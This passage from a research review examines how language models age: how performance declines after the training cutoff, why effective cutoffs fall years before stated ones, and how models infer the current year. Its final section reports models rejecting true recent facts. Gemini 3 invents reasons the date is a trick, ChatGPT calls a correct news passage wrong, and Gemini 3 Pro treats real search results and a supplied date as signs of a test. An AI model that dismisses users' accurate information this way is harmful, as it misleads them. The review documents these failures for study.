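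The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher than the control's on one news collection, 8% higher on abstracts of scientific papers and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened as the test documents got newer. In the larger news collection, 35% of the control's training documents came from the test years, compared with 6% in the smaller one. This gave the control a bigger advantage, so the 16% gap doesn't necessarily mean that the larger collection changes faster.

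Perplexity rose fastest for proper nouns and numbers. The outdated model did badly on people whose position in the news had changed, such as Jair Bolsonaro, Mike Pompeo and Jamal Khashoggi. Its performance also fell more on politics and sports than on lifestyle topics.

The researchers looked separately at 287 words that were common in the test documents but either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. They included "Novichok", the nerve agent used in an attack in England in 2018, and "Ardern", the surname of the woman who became New Zealand's prime minister in late 2017. The outdated model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. A model can copy a new word from earlier in a document, and perplexity fell from 695 the first time such a word appeared to 76 the second time, if the first was still within the stretch of text that the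 model could refer back to.

This suggests that outdated models should do better when the text they are given contains the answer. Lazaridou and colleagues found this with questions about news articles from 2009. Models whose training text ended in 2008 and in 2009 had the same F1 score, 0.47, when given the article. However, a one-year gap is a mild test. When models had to answer from memory who held a government post in a given month of 2019, accuracy fell substantially as the training cutoff moved back from 2019 toward 2012.

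Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, compared eight practical tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on labeled examples of each task, from one period at a time. They kept the test set fixed and compared each result with that of a model fine-tuned on examples from the test set's own period. A line fitted to the differences gives an average loss per year of misalignment. For seven of the tasks, the losses in points out of 100 were:

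| Task | Loss per year |
|---|---|
| Guess a US politician's party from a tweet | 7.7 |
| Guess which of three outlets published an article | 5.5 |
| Summarize a news article | 1.4 |
| Identify how a news article frames an issue | 1.0 |
| Say whether a name in a tweet is a person, place or organization | 1.0 |
| Classify a technical term in a scientific abstract | 0.7 |
| Guess the star rating from a Yelp review | 0.3 |

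Two of these tasks use tweets, but performance drops eight times as much per year on one as on the other, so the kind of text can't explain the drop by itself.

On tweets from 2020, the party-guessing model scored 78.0 when trained on 2020 tweets and 48.4 when trained on 2015 tweets. Part of this gap is unrelated to language. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in the 2015 data, and the reverse was true by 2020, so a model that had learned to guess "Republican" when in doubt would have made many more mistakes. The model also did worse on tweets older than its training data. When trained on 2020 tweets, it scored 45.8 on tweets from 2015, compared with 91.4 when trained on 2015 tweets.

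### Does fine-tuning repair old pretraining?

Luu and colleagues mostly varied the age of the labeled examples, though they also tried extra pretraining on text from the test period, which helped little. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues examined the age of the pretraining text more thoroughly in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They pretrained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then took five of Luu and colleagues' tasks and fine-tuned each model on examples from every available period.

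A one-year gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test lowered scores by 2.8 points on average. A one-year gap between the pretraining text and the test lowered them by 0.4 points, even though the comparison included models fine-tuned on examples from the same period as the test. Fine-tuning on recent examples is therefore the more effective update for these tasks, but it doesn't undo the effect of old pretraining text. At 0.4 points a year, pretraining text that is five years out of date would lower scores by about two points.

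The 2022 model did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years, so more varied training text probably isn't the only reason later models did better on recent tests. Common Crawl expanded in 2017, between the second and third versions of C4, which gave the later models more varied text, but a generally better model should also do better on old tests.

Performance fell more steeply when the test data was newer than the pretraining data than when it was older. This is partly because Longpre and colleagues made each version of the pretraining data by removing everything the crawler had copied after a given year. The 2022 version could therefore still contain pages from 2013, while the 2013 version could contain nothing from 2022.

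### Do larger models age more slowly?

The studies' results conflict on whether model size helps. Lazaridou and colleagues trained an outdated model with 60% more parameters. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower overall but rose just as quickly over time, and by late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date control did better. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, larger models lost more, with a year of pretraining age lowering the scores of 1.5-billion-parameter models by 0.4 points and those of 20-million-parameter models by less than 0.1.

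Liu and Ritter found the opposite with taggers. The smallest version of the T5 model, with 60 million parameters, lost 2.9% of its score between the 1996 and 2020 tests, while the version with three billion gained 0.7%. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarizes a study of more recent models by Zhu and colleagues, in which the newer ones were more capable but often declined faster on text from after their release.

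The differences between the tasks may explain this, though none of these studies tests that explanation. A tagger can recognize an unfamiliar name from the surrounding words, as in "the new prime minister, X, said", and a larger model is better at using such clues. When a task depends on facts, a larger model has learned more facts that can go out of date, while a very small one may never have learned them.

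### Does a fixed model always decline?

Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, warn against treating decline as inevitable. They distinguish whether an existing model gets worse on later text from whether retraining it on newer examples would make it better. Retraining can help even when the existing model is not getting worse.

They studied four tasks in which the correct answer doesn't change with time. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores. The "old" model learned from the earliest examples, and the "retrained" model learned from the latest examples available before the final test period:

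| Task | Years covered | Old model, first test period | Old model, last test period | Retrained model, last test period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find names in tweets | 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restore capital letters in news | 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Spot negative product reviews | 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Guess a news article's section | 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

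The old model improved on two tasks, and the decline was statistically significant only for guessing the section. Agarwal and Nenkova conclude that decline depends on the task.

But an old model can also score higher because the test got easier. All four RoBERTa taggers with scores for both 2018 and 2019 scored about ten points higher on the 2019 tweets, whichever year they were trained on, so those tweets were probably easier to tag. Agarwal and Nenkova point out that Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, which made later tweets longer, with more names in them. They use this to argue against relying on a single test year, but the change also makes it hard to tell whether a fixed model has declined.

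Comparing two models on the same test avoids this problem, and in that comparison the models trained on newer examples did better on all four tasks. Luu and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest.

Pretraining seems to protect models from the largest drops in performance. When Agarwal and Nenkova used tweets from 2014 to train a tagger that had no pretraining, its score fell from 21.8 on tweets from 2015 to 10.1 on tweets from 2019. RoBERTa's results show that old labeled examples need not do much harm. However, its pretraining text overlapped in time with all the test periods, so the results don't show that a model performs well on text from after its pretraining.

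### One model for each crawl year

The studies so far mostly used news, tweets and reviews, and the models are small by current standards. Thomas and colleagues, whose measurements of drift in three web corpora appear earlier, also tested whether that drift affects models. For each corpus, they pretrained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each crawl year, using 8.2 billion tokens every time, and tested it on text from every year. They reported the excess loss:

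excess loss(*s*, *t*) = *L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*)

Here *L*(*s*, *t*) is the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on text from year *t* of a model trained on text from year *s*. The formula compares that model with one trained on the test year itself. These invented losses show why the comparison is needed:

| | Tested on 2014 text | Tested on 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2014 text | 2.90 | 3.10 |
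| Trained on 2020 text | 2.96 | 3.00 |

The 2014 model's loss is 0.20 higher on the 2020 text than on the 2014 text. But the 2020 text is harder even for the model trained on it, which has a loss of 3.00. The excess loss from being six years out of date is therefore 3.10 − 3.00 = 0.10, or about 11% higher perplexity. The 2020 model's excess loss on the 2014 text is 2.96 − 2.90 = 0.06.

Thomas and colleagues found the same pattern in all three corpora. Excess loss was smallest between neighboring years and grew smoothly as the gap between years widened. It grew faster when a model trained on earlier text was tested on later text than in the reverse case.

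This asymmetry makes sense for web crawls, since a 2020 crawl still contains plenty of text from and about 2014, while a 2014 crawl contains no reports of later events. Anyone using a model on text newer than its training data therefore sees the larger drop in performance.

### Scores that rise with the year

Later text is not always harder for a model. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, without web access on two datasets with dated examples. From *StreamingQA* (2022), they used 16,307 questions based on news articles published between 2007 and 2020, which the models had to answer from memory. In the other dataset, SCIDOCA, a model reads a paragraph from a scientific paper with the citations hidden and picks the missing ones from a list of candidates. Its 70,000 examples come from papers published between 2012 and 2025. Both models did better on later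 years of the news questions and worse on later years of the citation task.

All of the articles are several years older than the models, so the rise on the news questions doesn't mean that the models predict the future well. The models may have trained on more text about the events of 2019 than of 2008, which would be an effect of temporal skew. The questions could also have become easier. For example, a question based on a 2008 article may be about a minor detail that few later pages repeat, while more of the 2020 questions may be about widely covered events.

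Scores on the citation task might have declined because the models had read less about the newer papers. Papers from 2025 had little time to attract citations and discussion before the models' training data ended. But the candidates include every paper the source paper cites, so if newer papers cite more work, the models have more wrong answers to choose from. Scores would then fall even if the models knew the papers from every year equally well. Comparing models with different training cutoffs on the same questions would help separate these explanations.

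A simple comparison of scores before and after a model's cutoff has similar problems. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) reports that nine recent models scored between 6 and 24 percentage points lower on puzzles posted after their cutoffs than on puzzles posted in 2020 or earlier. Only 56 of the puzzles came after the cutoffs, and only three of the nine drops are more than twice their standard error. The old puzzles may have been in the training data, or the new ones may be harder.

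*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that such a comparison can suggest memorization when there is none. Zhang and Stadie gave four leading models forecasting questions whose outcomes all came after the models' cutoffs. The usual before-and-after check still pointed to memorized answers, because models have more background knowledge about times close to their cutoffs. Scores can therefore drop on later questions even if a model never saw the answers to the earlier ones.

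### Predicting next year's score

If scores change from year to year, an average over many years may be a poor guide to how a model will do next. Thomas and colleagues tested this with 19 open models (13 models and "thinking" variants of six of them) on 12 dated datasets. The tasks included answering questions about medicine and company reports, classifying patents and rating the severity of software flaws. For each model and dataset, they predicted a year's score from earlier years only:

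| Prediction based on | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average of all earlier years | 3.1 |
| Latest year alone | 2.0 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 |

Using only the latest year cut the error by about a third, and the more elaborate forecast added little. Errors grew as the year used for the prediction got older, and the largest errors grew the most.

Old scores can also lead people to pick the wrong model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, for each of the 11 years tested, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average score over the earlier years, but a thinking version of Qwen3-32B was the best of the 19 models in ten of the 11. The averages included years before Qwen overtook Llama.

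The benefit is smaller when the aim is to rank models rather than predict their exact scores. When a test becomes harder for every model, all the predictions are wrong by a similar amount, but the order of the models stays the same. Removing the error that all 19 models shared reduced the advantage of using the latest year from 35% to 26%. With monthly scores, the advantage fell from 20% to 3%, and picking the model that had done best in the latest month worked less well than using the old average.

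These results reflect the age of the tests as well as the age of the models, because a benchmark result can go out of date even when the training data cover the whole period. Thomas and colleagues also tested two Gemma 3 models on Reddit posts from 2012 to 2019, asking them to judge whether each image and title was genuine. All of the posts were several years older than the models' August 2024 cutoff, yet scores rose substantially from the earlier posts to the later ones, and scores on older posts again poorly predicted scores on newer ones.

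The pattern also holds in the months after each model's training data ended. In those months, on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, the latest month's score predicted the next month's with 49% less error than the average of all earlier months did.

### New names or different text?

No study fully separates the drop in performance caused by new people and events from the drop caused by changes in style, topic or the crawler, but some results limit how much these causes could contribute.

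New words could explain at most about half of the gap between the two models, by a rough calculation from Lazaridou and colleagues' figures. The 287 new words occurred 87,636 times in 24,000 test documents. At the collection's average of 551 words per document, that is about 0.7% of all the words. If the control model had predicted every one of them with certainty, its advantage on them would have been 0.0066 × log(110), or about 0.031 per word of text. The whole gap was log(22.45 / 21.11), or about 0.062. The true share is probably much smaller than half, since no model predicts new words perfectly.

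The calculation leaves out familiar names in new roles. "Pompeo" was not a new word in 2018, but Mike Pompeo became secretary of state that year, and the words around the name changed. Common nouns also contributed a lot to the overall decline because there are so many of them. Some of their contribution may also reflect new events, since a story about a nerve agent changes how often words such as "poison" and "embassy" appear.

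*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) tested the effect of vocabulary separately, in a more extreme case. Kocur trained language models only on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, then measured how well they predicted words from that period and later words in matching sentences. The largest model did about 3.1 bits per byte worse on the later words, a very large difference. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. Because the sentences matched, the words themselves probably caused most of the difference. However, the test covered a century of new vocabulary, so it is little help in estimating how much worse a model gets in two years.

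Computer code makes it easier to separate the effect of new facts from the effect of a recent date. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests whether models can use different versions of software libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. On functions that did not change between versions, scores stayed flat even for the newest versions, so a recent date alone did not lower them. On functions that changed, scores fell by 4.8 points across versions released before a model's cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

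GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tended to score lower on the changed functions in newer versions, even though their cutoffs came after every version in the test. *LibEvoBench* attributes the decline to there being less code that used the newer versions by the time of training. If the same is true of news, a model may know little about a minister who took office a few months before its cutoff.

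Thomas and colleagues' yearly models can't separate these causes, because the training and test text both come from the crawl. After the 2017 expansion, for example, the unfamiliar topics and style of newly crawled sites would add to the excess loss between 2016 and 2017, even if the pages were old.

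## Why can a model's knowledge end before its stated cutoff?

A developer usually gives one date for the end of a model's training data, the reported cutoff. But the data come from many sources, and a model may have learned an older version of one source than of another. Cheng and colleagues therefore define a model's effective cutoff for a given source as the date of the version it fits best. In their example, someone asks a model with a reported cutoff in 2023 for tax advice, but its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

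### Finding the version that fits best

Wikipedia is useful for measuring this because its articles change often and the old versions remain available. Cheng and colleagues downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most-edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of results, which removed oddities such as an article that had briefly become a redirect, and averaged the rest.

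Some models have lower perplexity than others on all text, so the researchers rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

relative perplexity(*m*) = (*P*(*m*) − lowest *P*) / (highest *P* − lowest *P*)

Here *P*(*m*) is the average perplexity for month *m*. The month that scores 0 is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. These invented numbers are for a model with a reported cutoff of January 2023:

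| Version of the articles | Perplexity | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 12.4 | 0.25 |
| January 2020 | 12.0 | 0.00 |
| January 2021 | 12.2 | 0.13 |
| January 2022 | 12.8 | 0.50 |
| January 2023 | 13.6 | 1.00 |

This model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is January 2020, three years before its reported cutoff. The 2021 version fits almost as well, so "around 2020" would be a fairer description, and the researchers also advise against reading too much into the exact month. The rescaling hides how deep the dip is, because a curve of the same shape that ran from 12.00 to 12.16 would have the same relative values.

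News articles need a different test because new articles don't replace old ones. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for the point where it began to rise. For models trained on web crawls that ended in 2020, it rose early that year, about when expected. They couldn't test newer models this way because Common Crawl had removed the newspaper's articles from its recent dumps.

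### Gaps of three to five years

The Wikipedia test gave much less tidy results. The table shows models that Cheng and colleagues tested, plus two newer ones that van Adrichem and colleagues tested with the same method. The second column gives the date of the newest Wikipedia copy that the developers added or, where that doesn't apply, the date when the crawls or all the training data end.

| Model | Newest data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia | Gap |
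|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | March 2020 (Wikipedia) | March 2020 | none |
| FalconRW | February 2023 (crawls) | January 2020 | 3 years 1 month |
| OLMo | early 2023 (Wikipedia) | early 2020 | about 3 years |
| RedPajama | March 2023 (Wikipedia) | June 2019 | 3 years 9 months |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 (all data) | May 2019 | 4 years 7 months |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 (all data) | September 2018 | 5 years 3 months |

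Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile have knowledge cutoffs that exactly match the date of the corpus's Wikipedia copy. Van Adrichem and colleagues list a six-month error for these models only because they measure from the latest date in the training data as a whole.

Differences in how hard the articles are to predict can't explain these results, because every model was tested on the same articles and the best-fitting months still differ. Model size also mattered little in the original study, where Pythia models from 460 million to 12 billion parameters all fit the same month best, although the smaller models' curves were noisier.

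The dates for the newer models are less certain. The two smallest Llama 3.2 models have the same reported cutoff, but their effective cutoffs are 18 months apart (November 2020 and May 2019). The original set of articles also stops in April 2023. If the later team's set did too, a model with data up to December 2023 would show a gap of at least eight months, however well it had learned the newest text.

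The method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which companies don't make available for many commercial models. It also tests only the most-edited articles, which tend to be about subjects that get a lot of coverage. Other websites probably copy those articles more often than an obscure chemist's biography, so the effective cutoff for the biography could well be later.

### Ten old copies against one new one

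To find out where the gaps came from, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training text for copies of the same articles. They kept the ten closest matches for each article and counted a match as a copy if it differed from one of the monthly versions by less than 20% of its characters. They assigned each copy to the month whose version it most resembled.

RedPajama's developers included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training text were versions from before 2023. The model best fit versions from around mid-2019, when most of the older copies were dated. The search for these copies probably didn't create the imbalance, because it used the newest version of each article as its query, which should have favored new copies.

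Much of the old text came from new Common Crawl dumps. A dump from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, partly because other websites copy an article once and never update it. A developer who adds the latest dump to update a model therefore also adds more old copies. Recent dumps still help somewhat. OLMo used about 20 dumps, compared with five for RedPajama, and OLMo's effective cutoff is later.

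Deduplication should remove repeated text, but it missed many of these copies:

- FalconRW's developers excluded every page from wikipedia.org. Copies on other sites remained, including two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their footnote numbers.
- The makers of C4 removed repeated passages of three sentences. Two copies of the article on Natalie Portman survived because their line breaks differ.
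- In RedPajama's crawl data, the same text from the article on Adam Sandler appears ten times, although the developers had removed duplicates paragraph by paragraph.

Old copies of an article can move a model's effective cutoff earlier by outnumbering newer ones. Suppose a training set contains ten old copies of an article about a country and one new copy. The old copies name Smith as prime minister, the new one names Jones, and the rest of the text is identical. A model that matched these frequencies would give Smith a probability of about 91% and Jones about 9%.

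If the article is 100 tokens long and the model's perplexity on the old version is 12.0, its perplexity on the new version is 12.0 × 10^(1/100), or about 12.3. One name has changed, and the model considers the new name ten times less likely. The older version therefore fits better, even though the model has read the newer one. (A real model can also use context, such as a date elsewhere in the text, to choose between the names.)

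Removing exact duplicates would leave one copy of each version and make the two names equally likely. But if each of the ten old copies has slightly different footnotes, all ten stay. The developer could instead repeat the new copy. Including it three times would raise the probability of Jones to 3/13, or 23%, and including it ten times would make the names equally likely.

Repetition made models trained on the Pile more up to date because the Pile contains three copies of its March 2020 Wikipedia and relatively little Common Crawl text. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp dip at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Deduplication made this model more out of date because it removed the deliberate copies and left many of the accidental ones.

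### Asking about dated events

Users mostly want to know whether a model's knowledge covers recent events, not which version of Wikipedia it fits best. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMLagBench* by asking models questions, which also works on models whose probabilities aren't available. They grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 into stories, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions about them, and kept the 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have known before the news broke. The final questions are secret, but a published example of the type asks who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024.

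Each model had to answer briefly or reply "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3, which had also drafted the questions, scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators.

An algorithm called PELT then looked for changepoints, which are dates when a model's average score shifts. It divides the answers, in order of the events' dates, into segments so as to minimize

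total cost = misfit within the segments + penalty × number of changepoints

Without the penalty, the algorithm could lower the cost by putting a changepoint after almost every question. Pęzik and colleagues treat a drop at a changepoint as a possible end of training data. The table gives some of their results:

| Model | Reported cutoff | Changepoints | Refusals after the last changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|
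| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 86% |

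Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about events after a certain date, even if its pretraining data covered those events. A refusal scores 0, just like a wrong answer, so the researchers counted refusals separately in the last column. The count shows where refusals may have lowered a score, but not how the model would have scored without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nearly every question about events after June 2024, so its score may understate its knowledge. The result for gpt-oss-120b is better evidence of missing knowledge, because the model answered about two-thirds of the later questions and got most of those wrong.

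Of the 35 models, 22 had at least two changepoints. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have partial cutoffs, with a main round of pretraining that ended in early 2023 and a more limited update later.

The end of a training phase may explain the early cutoff in some models, but it's a doubtful explanation for February 2023. Thirteen of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a changepoint in that month, and nine developers are unlikely to have finished a phase of training at the same time. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web may have contained less text about later events. Common Crawl's news feed did shrink from 2023, as described earlier. Developers may also have shared a source that ended around then.

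Guesses and grading errors add some noise. A model can guess the winner of a tennis semifinal because there are only two possibilities, and the grader might give a high score to a model that thinks a recently deceased boxer is still alive. For one model the researchers checked, only 20 of 252 answers about events after its cutoff got full marks. The questions come from 11 US and British news outlets, so the changepoints may not apply to news from elsewhere.

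The two methods can give very different dates for the same model. Llama 3.1 8B, which has a reported cutoff of December 2023, fits Wikipedia from May 2019 best, but the chat version answers questions about events fairly steadily until March 2023. Both results can be true because a model can know about an event from 2022 and still predict the 2019 wording of an article more easily. Van Adrichem and colleagues also got much closer to the end of the training data by looking at the model's choice of verb tense, so the Wikipedia date is a poor estimate of when a model's knowledge stops.

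*ViAdminShift* (2026) shows the same difference in current models' answers. It tests whether they know about a 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89% to 100% of the time on one set of questions about places the reform had merged into others. Most models that knew about the reform would still look outdated in a test like this, but would look up to date if the question mentioned the reform. The paper suggests that the old map may dominate the models' answers because there is so much older text about it, though it did not examine the training data.

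### Is the web still writing about recent months?

People keep writing about events long after they happen, so even a perfectly deduplicated crawl would contain less about its last few months than a later crawl would contain about those same months. Old copies therefore can't fully explain a model's weak knowledge of the latest events.

If this were the main problem, scores should fade gradually toward the reported cutoff. The public leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues includes newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gives an average score for every month. The table lines up five models by their reported cutoffs:

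| Model | 5 months before | 3 months before | 2 months before | 1 month before | Cutoff month | 1 month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.82 | 1.71 | 1.57 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

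GPT-5's scores decline gradually over several months, as one would expect if pages about recent events were still being added to the web when the data was collected. Gemini 3 Pro's scores stay steady until two months before its cutoff, then drop sharply. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on events from November 2024 than on events from the previous spring, for which its score fell to 0.54. Grok 4 could answer many questions about the month after its reported cutoff, so a published date can also be too early.

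Claude Opus 4.5 has a reported cutoff of August 2025, but its score fell from 1.50 for events in December 2024 to 0.21 for events in March 2025. People had five months to write about the March events before the cutoff, so unfinished coverage alone can hardly explain the low score. The model may have trained on little text from 2025, or it may have refused to answer.

Each monthly score is based on only about 30 questions, so differences of about 0.2 may be due to chance. The models are also hard to compare because developers choose their own data and may define the cutoff differently.

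No study appears to isolate the effect of unfinished coverage. Li and Shi found that models recognize events from 2023 less often than equally prominent ones from 2021, and *LibEvoBench* found weaker knowledge of recent software versions. Both results fit this explanation, but neither study controlled what was in the training data. A cleaner test would be to train otherwise identical models on crawls from January, April and July 2024 and test them on the same events from December 2023. If the models trained on later crawls answered better, the improvement would show how much the January crawl had missed.

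### Which date do developers publish?

In the comparison by Pęzik and colleagues, 12 of the 35 models had no published cutoff, including those from DeepSeek and Mistral, and another had two different dates in different documents.

When a developer doesn't state a cutoff, researchers who want to know whether a model could have seen a test's answers have to guess the date. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, infers missing cutoffs from release dates. *Reconstruction* (2026), which tests whether models can work out a paper's idea from its list of references, assumes a missing cutoff falls 116 days before release. That was the shortest known gap among Claude, GPT and Gemini models. If the developer gives only a month, *Reconstruction* uses the last day of that month.

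Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, lists a "training data cutoff" separately from a "reliable knowledge cutoff". Anthropic defines the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The definition includes no test or threshold, so outsiders can't check how the company chose the date.

The two dates can be months apart. The same page gives February 2025 as the reliable cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the model's training data. The help page doesn't mention the earlier date, so a user who read only that page might trust the model on events from May 2025, three months after Anthropic's own reliable cutoff.

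The current comparison table in Anthropic's *Models overview* also shows one date per model and refers readers to a separate site for both cutoffs, which makes the two easy to confuse. For instance, *ORQA* uses January 2025 as the pretraining cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6, but the help page lists August 2025 as the end of the model's training data.

For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. The end of that month is only 63 days before the model's release, so the 116-day rule would already be wrong for it. The matching dates also imply that the model's knowledge of the last month of its training data is about as reliable as its knowledge of earlier months, which would be a clear change from Haiku 4.5. The *LLMLagBench* questions can't test this because, as of August 2026, they still stopped at October 2025.

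## What year does a model assume it is, and can it be brought up to date?

A model that treats the end of its training data as the present can mistake true reports of later events for errors or jokes. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 and could not convince it that the year was 2025. Karpathy wrote in a post, which van Adrichem and colleagues cite, that the model "kept inventing reasons" why this must be a trick. This happened the day before the model's release, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the pretraining data ran only through 2024 and that the model had no internet connection at first. It accepted the date once it could look up current information.

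In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison posted an example in which he asked Google's image model, Nano Banana, for the key events of December 2024. The response described that month as still in the future. Missing data is a less likely explanation in this case, because Google's documentation gives June 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff.

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes how this earlier Gemini model attributed dates in 2025 to a wrong clock on the user's computer. When asked about this, the model apologized and then described April 3, 2025 as about a year away.

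*Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes a similar case from that year. Earp asked ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had received the prize, which she won in October 2025. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it and that Earp probably meant the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, which she shared in 2024. When Earp pasted in a New York Times passage that mentioned the Nobel, ChatGPT called the passage wrong and recommended a correction. The model gave an older, true fact about a much-covered person in place of the newer one.

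A model can have the same problem even when its answer is correct. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some products let users read a version of it. In the February 2026 blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War and got the right name, Pete Hegseth. But the reasoning described the search results, which dated from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, as satire or an alternate reality. When another prompt included the current date, the reasoning treated it as further evidence of a test. The user found that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, but that the model produced a lot of unnecessary text to reach them. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model also treated a nonfiction newsletter about recent events as fiction while editing it.

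These accounts come from people who noticed something odd, so they can't show how common the problem is, and newer models may behave differently. But the end of the training data, or cutoff, is a poor guess at the current date for any model. If a developer releases a model six months after its cutoff and people use it for the next 18 months, their use falls, on average, 15 months after the cutoff.

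### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the assumed year in two ways. For the associative current year, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and looked at the next word. If the model predicts "was", it is treating 1960 as the past. They repeated this for a range of years and counted present and future verbs together, because "is" can refer to either, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The associative current year is the first year *y* for which

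P(was or were | *y*) < P(is, are or will | *y*)

Suppose that after "In 2022 there", a model gives the past verbs a combined probability of 60% and the other three verbs a combined 33%. After "In 2023 there", the figures are 41% and 52%. The model's associative current year is then 2023.

A model's declarative current year is the year it outputs when prompted for the current year. The researchers measured it by averaging the answers to ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is" for models with only pretraining and "As of today, what is the year?" for chat models.

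Verb tense was a fairly good guide to the end of the pretraining data. Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the associative year differed from the end of the data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method that Cheng and colleagues applied to old versions of Wikipedia. The perplexity method finds the version of a document that a model fits best, not the end of the model's data, so its larger gap doesn't simply mean that it is less accurate.

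The 13 models are also a fairly easy test. Five have data ending in 2020 and eight in 2023, so guessing 2023 for all of them would give an average error of only 1.15 years. The tense method does tell the two groups apart, giving 2019 or 2020 for the five older models and 2021 to 2024 for the rest. A version with months had a slightly lower average error, 0.75 years, but it put OLMo 2 7B in January 2029, five years too late.

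Asking a model for recent facts gives a much earlier date. The researchers wrote prompts about 18 recurring events and positions, such as the most recent Winter Olympics and the latest UK prime minister. OLMo 2 models with only pretraining gave an answer that was current in 2023 4% of the time. In 81% of cases, they gave an answer that had been correct earlier, and the rest of their answers were wrong for any year. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts, and about a quarter of their responses were current.

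The models also failed to match named events to the right tense. They still favored past verbs after "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", which refers to 2028. A model that uses the right tense after the number 2028 can therefore still use the wrong one for an event planned for that year.

### Where the two years come from

The associative year comes from pretraining. The OLMo 2 models switched tense at 2021 or 2022 after the first stage of pretraining and at 2023 or 2024 after the second. These years are more than a decade later than 2008 and 2010, the years named most often in their pretraining text.

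The tense a model uses for a year depends on which verbs appear with that year in its training text, not on how often the year appears. A corpus may mention 2008 more often than 2023, but most mentions of 2008 are in the past tense, while more of the sentences about 2023 are in the present or future. When the researchers counted the verbs that followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text, the switch from past tense came at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second, close to where the models themselves switched.

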